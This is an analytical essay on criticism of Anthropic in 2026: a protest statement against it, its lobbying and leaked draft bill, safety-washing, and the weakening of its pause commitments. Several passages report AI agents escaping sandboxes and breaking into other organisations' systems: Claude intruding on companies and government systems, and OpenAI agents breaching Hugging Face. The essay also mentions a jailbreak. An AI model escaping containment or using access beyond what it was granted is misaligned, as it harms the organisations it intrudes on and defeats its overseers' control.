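The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit, led the best-known protest of this kind, *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It appeared on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic went public. Frank (2026), in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*, reported about 430 signatures by the following evening, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 by 24 November.

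In a three-sentence text, the signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to be first with recursively self-improving AI despite having warned about it, and of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. They add that the company has "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". They conclude that Anthropic is not a safe AI company and is making a "reckless attempt to amass power".

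The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) calls the signatories a "rare coalition", which is fair. They include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. Elmore and Soares signed, and so did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, which promotes open models, also signed, as did the head of the Authors Guild and xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin. Connor Leahy, who in 2019 dropped his plan to publish a copy of GPT-2, signed as a director of the campaign group ControlAI.

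People with such different views could agree partly because the statement does not call for any particular policy, such as a pause, which Verdon's movement would oppose, or open models, which many safety researchers consider dangerous. It also names two dangers, loss of control and concentrated power, and signatories need to worry about only one. Dan Hendrycks, who runs CAIS, emphasised concentrated power. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, quotes him as saying that the signatories, despite their disagreements, are wary of any company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

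Even someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible can condemn the attempt to build it. Newport argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can create it. But someone who is sure a gun is unloaded can still object when a person who believes it is loaded points it at a crowd.

The coalition's breadth is good evidence that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but much weaker evidence that nobody should build superintelligence, because some signatories want companies to build it sooner.

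### The factual charges and the moral one

According to Constantin, when CAIS announced the statement, it accused Anthropic of dropping its unilateral pause commitments in February, lobbying to weaken AI safety bills, and warning about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a core advantage.

The charge about the pause commitments is correct, although "quietly" is a harsh word for a change that Anthropic published and Amodei has defended publicly. The charge about investors concerns a real tension, because Anthropic spends heavily on the kind of research Amodei has warned companies about.

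The lobbying charge is harder to settle. Elmore writes that Anthropic privately lobbies for mostly the same things as other AI companies, but she offers no documents that an outsider could check. The public record is mixed. Anthropic helped to pass California's SB 53, but its draft federal bill would have overridden much state law. The draft was a variation on another proposal, the Frontier Act. Mowshowitz judged the draft stronger than the Frontier Act in some ways, weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing. A company might want federal rules to replace state ones because the federal rules are weaker or because it prefers one set of rules to fifty, and calling the lobbying "self-serving" assumes the first motive.

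None of this settles whether joining the race is reckless. If Anthropic had kept every pledge and never spoken to a legislator, it would still be building a technology it considers dangerous, and Elmore would still condemn it. Someone else could accept all three charges and still want Anthropic to win because they fear who would win otherwise.

### What Soares asks of a company that builds anyway

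Soares is less sure than Elmore that building AI is always wrong, but he thinks a company that builds it must do "everything in your power" to change the circumstances that supposedly force it to. If Anthropic races only because others would race without it, then ending the race should be its first priority. By this standard, backing some good laws is not enough if the company could have done more.

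Among other things, Soares asks for candour. He describes a television interview in September in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei changed the subject, and came closest to answering when he said that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". Voters and politicians are unlikely to end a race if the people who understand it best play down the danger. Amodei has written at length about catastrophic risks and could say so in reply, but far more people watch television than read his essays.

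Soares leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which now works towards a global treaty. By that standard, Anthropic's draft bill was a poor effort. In a statement reproduced by Mowshowitz, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Cimino, said the draft left out some of what the company wanted, partly because ideas such as those in Amodei's essay on pacing were too new and the company was still working out whether and how to turn them into law. The essay had appeared only in September, which reasonably excuses a few weeks' delay. But by then Anthropic had been justifying its work by its competitors' behaviour for years, and a company that took seriously the duty Soares describes would have drafted such a law much earlier.

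Soares published his criticism on 19 November, before Anthropic delayed its next training run and moved staff to safety work. Those steps changed Anthropic's conduct, but they will affect its circumstances only if other companies respond.

### If one company stays out

The obvious reply is that abstaining leaves the field to less careful developers. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) calls humanity's passage through powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable". If he is right, a company that quits avoids blame but makes no one safer, and its researchers and customers go to its rivals. It also gives up the influence that the race to the top depends on. Even CA23, who considers Anthropic's strategy deeply flawed, thinks Anthropic's models obviously behave better in ordinary use than OpenAI's.

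Some people who have studied the danger closely find this argument persuasive enough to join. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) recalls leading a team at a large philanthropic funder to investigate whether transformative AI would come soon and turn out badly. He then took a job at Anthropic helping to design Claude's character.

Elmore answers that Anthropic's defenders compare a world in which Anthropic builds superintelligence with one in which somebody worse does, and leave out a world in which Anthropic uses its money and standing to stop everyone from building it. She adds that the whole industry has adopted the same excuse. If five companies each keep going because the other four will, each helps make the race look inevitable to the others.

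The reply also assumes that a careful company will stay careful while it competes. According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. It then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. At each step, a company can tell itself that falling behind would be worse.

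Winning narrowly might not help much either. CA23 infers from Anthropic's behaviour that the company plans to race to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then use its lead for safety research before going further. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. If so, a careful winner would have a few weeks to solve problems that researchers have failed to solve for years, unless its competitors agreed to wait.

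Amodei also objects that campaigners in 2023 and 2024 demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it. This objection has some force against anyone who wants to ban the research based on a theoretical argument. CA23 likewise accepts that Anthropic's strategy might be the best one if the risk of misalignment is negligible. But Anthropic can't use that defence while it tells the public that the risk is serious. It would have to say what level of risk it considers acceptable, and who should decide.

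### Offers to slow down together

Some companies now ask for the coordinated limits their critics want, and the heads of several rivals have welcomed Amodei's call for a slower pace. On 30 November Amodei also announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic could not have made this offer to its rivals if it had never built a frontier model.

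Critics answer that such calls depend on what others do, so each company can endorse a slowdown and keep developing AI. The argument for dropping Anthropic's pause commitments was likewise that a company keeping them would fall behind without making the world much safer. In *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment*, CAIS describes a vicious cycle in which weaker commitments speed up development and faster development tempts companies to weaken their commitments again.

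This answer is right about the longest waits Amodei has proposed, which he wants the whole industry to adopt, but wrong about the six-week delay in training, which Anthropic began without waiting for anyone. The pause on releases was also unilateral, but it does less to meet the moral objection, because a company can keep using an unreleased model to build the next one.

A conditional promise can still be useful. Countries often sign treaties that bind them only once enough others have joined, so no country has to disarm first. But such a treaty states exactly what each party must do and how the others will check. A chief executive who says that everyone should slow down has promised nothing until somebody specifies those details. Zarkesh expects this to be difficult, since any method of setting the pace will favour some labs over others and leave room for judgement calls.

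### Why a good grade is no answer

The Future of Life Institute's panel ranked Anthropic first in July. On the day of the November statement, the institute published a page headlined *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). The institute's chair, president and chief government affairs officer all signed the statement.

These positions are compatible because the AI Safety Index measures how well a company manages the dangers of its work. It gives credit for better tests, firmer policies and fuller disclosure. Of its 37 indicators, the one closest to whether a company should be doing the work at all is whether it has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence for now. A company could lose that point, do well on everything else and keep racing. A company that gave up frontier AI would eventually drop out of the Index rather than rise to the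 top, because the institute selects companies by how well their models perform.

Higher grades could still change some critics' minds. No company has scored above a C- for existential safety, which supports the claim that nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely. If the panel gave a company an A because it had shown it could control such a system, critics who care about results would have much less to object to, though Elmore would still ask who had given the company permission.

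### Why Anthropic in particular

The moral argument applies to every company trying to build superintelligence. Elmore says so outright, and the introduction to the statement describes Anthropic "and its rivals" as racing. Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, who did research at both OpenAI and Anthropic before resigning, wrote that neither was acting responsibly. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, notes that Gary Marcus, one of the signatories, called for a boycott of both companies' consumer products.

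Critics who object to Anthropic joining the race have as much reason, if not more, to object to some of its competitors doing so. Meta and xAI both failed Existential Safety in the Index, and Google DeepMind got a D, while Anthropic got a D+.

"Reckless" fits some companies better than others, because it usually means taking a known risk. Leaders who warn of catastrophe and build anyway are open to that charge. A company that dismissed the danger might only be negligent, though the public would be no safer. Critics who focus on the gap between what companies say and what they do therefore give companies a reason to stop warning people.

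The signatories say they chose Anthropic because it alone presents itself as an AI safety company and uses that reputation to advance its commercial and political aims. The share sale also gave them a chance to be heard by investors. Elmore's reason is more tactical. She thinks people hesitate to oppose an industry that seems to include one good company, and that if campaigners brought down only OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind, they would have won the race for Anthropic.

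Anthropic's usual defence does not address this criticism. In September a spokesperson told reporters that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Elmore could accept this claim and still object, because her complaint is that the comparison makes the whole industry look more acceptable.

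## The view that safety talk serves the company

Elmore thinks Anthropic's reputation for caution protects the whole AI industry. Other critics think talk about safety mainly benefits the company doing the talking. Some say warnings of danger advertise the product, some say companies ask for rules that will hurt their rivals, and some say much "safety research" is product development under another name. Evidence for one of these charges often does not support the others.

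### Danger as advertising

A company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also telling customers and investors that the model is very powerful. Critics said this about GPT-2 in 2019 and again when Anthropic restricted Mythos in April 2026. Mike Masnick wrote on the blog Techdirt that Anthropic's warnings could be "the greatest marketing hype ever" or proper caution, but were more likely something in between. People in the industry had told him that the model was good and useful, but not magical. According to Stan (2026), in *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*, Senator Bernie Moreno accused Anthropic's Dario Amodei of an "alarmist approach" and called his comments "panic-inducing" in October, about six weeks before the company sold shares to the public.

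The suspicion is reasonable, because outsiders usually can't test an unreleased model and investors will pay more for a powerful one. But Amodei was warning about AI before he had a company to promote. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper on which he was lead author while working at Google, described how learning systems could cause accidents.

Warning about danger can also invite government intervention. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) follows Anthropic over six months, from a 19,000-word essay of warnings to a shutdown by the White House. In June, days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Trump administration put export controls on both models and Anthropic cut off access to them. The immediate cause was a jailbreak (a way around the models' safeguards) that Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, had reported to the government. Anthropic's warnings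 may have had little to do with the controls, but a company that describes its product as a potential weapon makes it easier for officials to treat the product as one.

In its letter to Congress, which is on Calvin's list, Anthropic blamed Claude's intrusions on a misconfiguration. This played down its own model's misbehaviour, which a company would be expected to play up if its warnings were only advertising. Zimmermann (2026) reported in *Claude AI escapes isolated test environment, infiltrates three companies* that Anthropic found the intrusions by reviewing its own tests after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

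A misconfigured sandbox can explain how Claude was able to reach other companies' computers, but not why it broke into them. The difference matters to legislators because a company can correct a setting quickly, but nobody knows a reliable way to correct a model's goals. To its credit, Anthropic had looked for the incidents and disclosed them. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that in October the company told the government about further incidents, this time involving government systems, and that the White House responded with a reporting mandate.

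The letter therefore counts against the simple version of the advertising charge. It fits a subtler version, in which a company speaks freely about the dangers of AI in general but is more reassuring about its own product.

### Rules that hurt rivals

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry, or one company in it, gains control of the rules that are supposed to restrain it. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups.

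The economics behind this charge are sound. Suppose a law costs every developer $20 million a year in audits and paperwork. A company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04% of its revenue on compliance, while one with $100 million would spend 20%. A large company might welcome such a law even if it did nothing for safety. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, Sacks has since made a similar argument about a proposed federal threshold, saying that safeguards for advanced systems could burden smaller companies and independent developers more heavily.

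Anthropic answers that the laws it supports exempt small companies. California's SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which excludes nearly every start-up. This is a good reply to the charge about start-ups, but it doesn't cover rivals of Anthropic's own size. A law that requires what one company already does puts most of the burden on its competitors. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, complains that Amodei keeps asking the government to impose his own proposals on every frontier company. Safety advocates would reply that somebody has to go first, and that a law copied from a working practice is more likely to work.

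Amodei has said that he looked into the charge himself. In a post on X on 7 December, translated in 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), he describes his work in 2024 on SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risk. He spent hours a day on it for several weeks and read economic theory about regulatory capture. He concluded that capture is real in some industries but that the way critics apply the idea to AI makes almost no sense. He also says that one investor made mafia-style threats against the company to get it to oppose the bill.

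That account comes from an interested party, and Anthropic's record on SB 1047 can be read differently. The company asked the legislature to remove the state's power to enforce safety standards before harm occurs, and it gave the amended bill only cautious support. Amodei says he wanted the strongest bill that could pass. Either way, Anthropic was asking for a lighter burden on all large developers, including itself, which is hard to describe as an attempt to hurt its rivals.

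### The leaked draft bill

Anthropic's draft federal bill allows a closer look at this view because the company did not write it for the public. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October 2026. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) dates the last edits to 29 September and reports that the draft set thresholds of 10^25 computing operations and $500 million in revenue.

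Under Anthropic's draft AI safety bill, independent evaluators would have registered with the Commerce Department and periodically assessed developers and their models. Developers could have paid the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have had 72 hours to tell the department.

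Under the leaked bill described in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the government could have stopped a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court, which could halt the model for 45 days. No other agency could have suspended a model.

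The draft would have overridden three state laws on frontier AI: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which requires yearly outside audits. States would have kept their laws on child safety and civil rights.

Much of the criticism appears in Hashim (2026), *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. Anthropic's draft bill would displace the state laws and let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to sell "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The Frontier Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress, would also displace the state laws, but it sets standards for evaluators. Anthropic's draft required the court to decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and to weigh the harm that blocking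 a model would do to its developer, its users and the public. Calvin pointed out that the draft did not require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model alone. He thought the bill would probably make it even harder to get an order blocking a model.

Hashim also objected that the Commerce Department could never have set standards for evaluators or for a safe model, so only a new act of Congress could have strengthened the rules. That would be a strange choice for a company that expects AI to change very quickly. But Hashim found some parts better than the Frontier Act, including those on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research.

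Anthropic's answer changed as the criticism continued. A spokesperson first called the contents "sensible policies" that the company had been promoting since June. Then Cimino, its head of federal affairs, conceded that the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He said states should keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. He also said that the damage thresholds came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them.

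Cimino defended the court procedure by comparing it to how the government handles urgent workplace dangers. That precedent favours the critics on this point because, as Mowshowitz replied, the workplace law lets an official get a temporary order without even notifying the employer, so the danger stops before the argument begins.

In his December post, Amodei took responsibility for two mistakes. The company should not have presented the text as what looked like a complete bill, and the provisions on state law were too broad. He wrote that he had not read the draft because it was never a serious attempt to pass a law. He now wants federal rules to serve mainly as a minimum that states can exceed. He still defends the role of the courts, arguing that an agency with unlimited power to block models never has to reason carefully and may end up more lenient, while one that must convince a judge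 tends to be more rigorous. He admitted that Anthropic is not free of bias but asked critics not to dismiss its experience automatically.

The argument about courts is a plausible reason to make an agency explain itself to a judge, but it isn't a reason for the judge to weigh the harm on only one side.

The draft suggests a different kind of capture from the one Sacks described. Weak audits and a high bar for blocking models would have helped Anthropic's large competitors as much as Anthropic. They would also have suited a company that wanted protection from the government, and Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic worried more about officials using the rules against it than about restraining the industry. That fear is understandable after the June shutdown. People who sincerely feared catastrophe could have written such a bill, but it still favoured the company over the public it had been warning.

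### What other companies say and what they pay for

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee in May 2023 that the government should license the most powerful AI models. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, arguing that such rules should be federal, and in March 2025 it asked the White House to shield developers from state AI laws. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, became a major donor to Leading the Future, a political group that started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments and opposes strict state regulation. Brockman gave his own money, so his donations are weaker evidence of OpenAI's position than the company's official letters.

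Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Google then opposed California's SB 1047, and in 2025 it asked for a federal law to override state rules on frontier models. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. That same month, Meta refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and by September it was putting tens of millions of dollars into its own political group to support state candidates friendly to the industry.

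A company can want regulation and still think a particular bill is bad. But a company that objects to state laws because it prefers a federal one should work just as hard for a strong federal law. The AI Safety Index found that, across the industry, companies' actions on safety fall short of their rhetoric.

The gap between Meta's statements and its lobbying is arguably smaller than OpenAI's, because Meta has said less about catastrophe. That makes Meta more consistent, but it doesn't make its lobbying any better for the public. Anthropic has mostly spent in the other direction. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards, and Amodei says the company worked hard to stop earlier attempts to override state laws. This makes the wording of its own draft more surprising.

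### Safety research that also improves the product

Safetywashing means presenting ordinary commercial or capability work as a contribution to safety. Critics' best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers worried about AI risk helped to develop it to get systems to do what people want. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Later that year the company used the method to build ChatGPT, which set off the commercial race.

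Richard Ren and colleagues tried to measure the problem in *Safetywashing* (2024), a study led from the Center for AI Safety. They gave each of dozens of models a single capability score based on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, then calculated how closely results on various safety tests followed that score. If results on a safety test closely follow capability, a company can report progress on it just by training a bigger model.

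Scores on many of the safety tests, including popular ones for truthfulness and ethical knowledge, correlated closely with capability. Scores on bias tests correlated with it much less. On a test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons, more capable models were more dangerous. Ren and colleagues recommended that safety researchers report how closely their measures correlate with capability and concentrate on problems that making models bigger will not solve.

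Later models showed that even a close correlation between capability and safety can fail to hold. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that o3 gave false answers to 33% of the questions in a test about people, compared with 16% for the older o1, even though o3 was better at most tasks. The models that escaped from their sandboxes in 2026 were far more capable than any in the 2024 study. These cases make it harder for a company to pass off a more capable model as a safer one. They also weaken the charge that safety research is just capability research, because they suggest that capability alone does not produce safety.

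Some safety work plainly makes a product less attractive commercially. In a test Anthropic published in 2025, an early version of its filters against requests about weapons added 23.7% to the computing cost of running the model. Other work is harder to classify. For example, companies want to use AI to do safety research, but a model capable of that could probably also help build its successor. The project could be the most useful safety work in the industry or an excuse for recursive self-improvement, depending on how the company divides the model's time between the two, which outsiders can't see.

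### What the talk has cost Anthropic

In the registration document for its share offering, Anthropic warned investors that its positions on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that the possible consequences included investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in government contracts and trouble with staff visas. The company said it expected to keep speaking out and supporting political groups anyway.

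Such a warning is weak evidence of sincerity, since companies list every risk they can think of so that shareholders can't sue them for hiding one. It is better evidence that the risk is real, because the document also listed actual disputes with Washington, including a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and the possible return of the export controls.

The most expensive dispute was with the Defense Department, which had a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. When Anthropic refused to give up its red lines in February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. The label is meant for suppliers that might endanger national security, and it also gave military contractors a reason to stop using Claude. By early March, Anthropic was addressing the department so politely that Techdirt titled an article *Anthropic’s Statement To The ‘Department Of War’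 Reads Like A Hostage Note* (2026). In late October, the company was still fighting the label in court and had asked the full bench to rehear the case.

The break with the department also had some benefit for Anthropic's business, as Claude reached the top of Apple's chart of free apps the following weekend. But Anthropic could not have counted on that, and few companies would risk being shut out of military supply chains for app downloads. The refusal is strong evidence that its leaders will lose money over a principle. It is weaker evidence that they believe their own warnings of catastrophe, because the dispute was over what people might do with Claude, and a company could refuse those uses without believing that AI might escape human control.

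### When a warning is both useful and true

Outsiders can check a company's warnings even when the company may benefit from making them. A roofer who says that a roof is about to collapse probably wants the job but may still be right, so the owner should look at the beams or ask a roofer who won't be doing the repairs. Similarly, whatever Anthropic hoped to gain by announcing Mythos, independent researchers could examine some of the flaws it had found.

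Motives matter more when nobody can check the claim, or when the company is also proposing the remedy. In Stanton (2026), *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Amodei warns that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves. A company that sincerely believed this would support rules that could stop its own models, in private meetings as well as in essays. Amodei says Anthropic's private and public positions have always matched. Congress will test this in 2027, since he has promised to support mandatory audits, waiting periods and the power to block a dangerous release.

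A company's mistakes are also evidence of whether it is sincere, because a sincere company's mistakes should sometimes go against its own interests. The letter to Congress understated how worrying Claude's intrusions were, and the draft bill overrode more state law than Anthropic says it intended. Both errors favoured the company. Two errors are too few to establish a pattern, but they are a good reason to read Anthropic's next letter and bill closely.

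## Whether safety promises hold when they become expensive

AI companies made most of their safety promises between 2023 and early 2025, when few models came close to the dangers the promises described and companies gave up little by keeping them. By the time models came close to those dangers in 2026, several companies had weakened their promises to stop work. Two of them still stopped some of their work that autumn, although apparently no published rule required it.

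### Promises that slipped early

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders resigned, and said it was spreading the work across its research groups. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to 20%.

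The pledge was also smaller than it sounded. It covered a fifth of the computing capacity OpenAI had in 2023, so if that capacity tripled in a year, the team's share would have fallen below 7% of the total. OpenAI did not say how much it would give the team each year, so outsiders could not have worked out when the company fell behind.

Google published its safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro late. It had promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish a report with every significant new model, and it made a similar promise at the Seoul summit in 2024. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its best model at the time, on 25 March 2025, and within days anyone could use it free of charge. The model card followed on 16 April and contained little about dangerous capabilities. Google explained that the release had been "experimental". Sixty British politicians later signed an open letter accusing the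 company of breaking its Seoul promise. Keeping the promise would have been easy, since it would have delayed the release by three weeks at most, but Google got round it by relabelling the release.

Anthropic's early lapses were smaller, and it reported them itself. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The next version of the policy allowed six months, with Anthropic saying that rushing made the tests worse. In May 2025 the company narrowed its security standard so that it no longer had to protect models against sophisticated insiders, arguing that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from users. Eight days later it applied that standard to a model for the first time. Both explanations are reasonable, but each time Anthropic relaxed the rule at about the time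 it began to constrain the company.

### What the RSP required before 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, described the company's pause commitment as a promise "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to protect it from theft by non-state attackers and make a written case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to an acceptable level. If a model could dramatically accelerate AI progress, the company needed at least enough security to stop state-backed attackers.

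Anthropic's promise always had an exception, and *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of GovAI, traces how it grew. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The October 2024 revision widened this to cover any rival about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers thought the promise was unconditional. Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct that impression.

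On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, and two weeks later it replaced the whole policy.

### What version 3 put in its place

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals' actions from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Several of the company's earlier promises are now recommendations for the industry.

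| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Pause commitment | Anthropic will not train or deploy without adequate safeguards | Anthropic will delay only in two situations that depend on its competitors |
| Thresholds for AI research | Automating an entry-level researcher; dramatic acceleration | One threshold: fitting two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| Security after dramatic acceleration | Protection against state-backed attackers, at a minimum | Ambitious security research; protection against states is a recommendation to the industry |
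| Case that the risk is acceptable | Anthropic must make one at the lower threshold | A recommendation to the industry; Anthropic publishes risk reports instead |

The company kept its existing safeguards, including its filters against requests about biological weapons, but gave up its promises about stronger ones it had not yet built.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a highly capable model and "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when it has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model can argue convincingly that it has contained the risk. In that case, Anthropic would wait until its own safeguards were at least as good.

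Williams and Freund point out that this reverses the starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could lower them if a rival went without. Now it begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if its rivals do, or if it has a clear lead. If everyone knew exactly what each lab was doing, the old and new rules would often give the same answer. They differ when the facts are unclear, because the new rules then favour carrying on where the old ones favoured caution. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell which situation it is in.

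In exchange, Anthropic took on new duties to explain itself. Its regular risk reports must also cover some models it uses only internally. The chief executive and the employee in charge of the policy decide whether the risk is acceptable. If their case depends heavily on arguing that other companies' models are dangerous too, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, must also approve. Outside review is required only if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge its conclusions.

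Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals that it calls "not hard commitments". It has met some of them, including one to develop an internal method of finding ways around its weapons filters that did at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached this goal in October 2026, nearly three months early, though it had been only moderately confident of success when it set the goal. This is some evidence that a target can motivate a company even without a penalty for missing it, but Anthropic chose the target and judged for itself whether it had met it.

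### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' answer

Anthropic mainly argues that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If one company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful company would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

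Anthropic also argued that the old rules had not worked as planned. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would be a clear public signal that could persuade governments and rivals to act. But its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which meant it could no longer show that the risk was low, though the results did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial it supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such a trial ends. Meanwhile, the American government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety.

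Some of the later requirements may also have been impossible for one company to meet. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable governments was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept the old promise by defining the later safeguards loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but it said this would have gone against the policy's purpose.

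According to Williams and Freund, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also argued that the old rules could bias Anthropic's assessments of its models. If declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could force the company to pause, its staff would be under pressure to find that the model had not. He argued that removing the threat of a forced pause should make the assessments more honest.

Critics answer that the penalty gave the promise its value, because a pause would have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously enough to lose money over it. Williams and Freund doubt that a risk report that admitted to unacceptable risk and then defended the release would cause anything like the same reaction. They also argue that if the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should have campaigned harder for laws that bind everyone. Even so, they came to view the change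 more favourably as they studied it. They had never expected Anthropic to pause, and they would rather a company be honest about its limits than maintain a promise it won't honour.

That preference is fair, but Anthropic had options between an impossible promise and almost none. Williams and Freund suggest that it could have committed to minimum staffing or funding for its safety goals, or to board approval before releasing models above a certain capability. It could also have promised a pause of limited length. The case against pausing alone is much weaker for a six-week pause, which Anthropic managed nine months later, than for one that lasts until nobody can steal a model, which might take years.

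### Weaker promises at other companies

OpenAI's first safety framework, from December 2023, allowed it to release a model only if the risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and to continue developing one only if that risk was "high" or lower. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that allowed it to adjust its requirements in response to a rival's conduct. It promised to first confirm that the danger had really changed and announce the adjustment publicly, and to remain more protective than the rival. The same revision still required OpenAI to halt development of a model with "critical" capabilities until it had specified adequate safeguards.

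Google DeepMind wrote in May 2024 that if a model reached a danger threshold before safeguards were ready, the company would pause deployment or development, or take other steps such as more precise testing. In February 2025, it added its own clause about rivals.

One of Meta's safety commitments depended on what its competitors released. In February 2025 the company promised to stop developing any model that posed a "critical" risk, meaning the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival had already released a model that could do the same damage, Meta's would no longer be unique, so Meta could argue that its promise did not apply.

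According to Axios, the reviewers for the AI Safety Index judged in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier pause commitments, and called this "moving the goalposts". Several of the reviewers have campaigned about AI risk and were unlikely to be lenient, but the main texts are public, so anyone can compare the versions. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai and Mistral avoid this criticism mainly because they had no published framework to weaken.

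### The threshold Anthropic said it had met

Anthropic revised its new threshold for AI research twice before it was met. In April 2026 the company explained that the threshold required a doubling of overall progress in AI, and that doubling its researchers' productivity would not be enough. In July, version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* narrowed the threshold again. If progress would have slowed to half its earlier speed without AI tools, and the tools keep it at that earlier speed, then AI has doubled the rate of progress. The threshold does not count this, because the overall trend has not changed. Anthropic says it excludes such cases because it wants to detect runaway acceleration, and a steady trend may simply continue.

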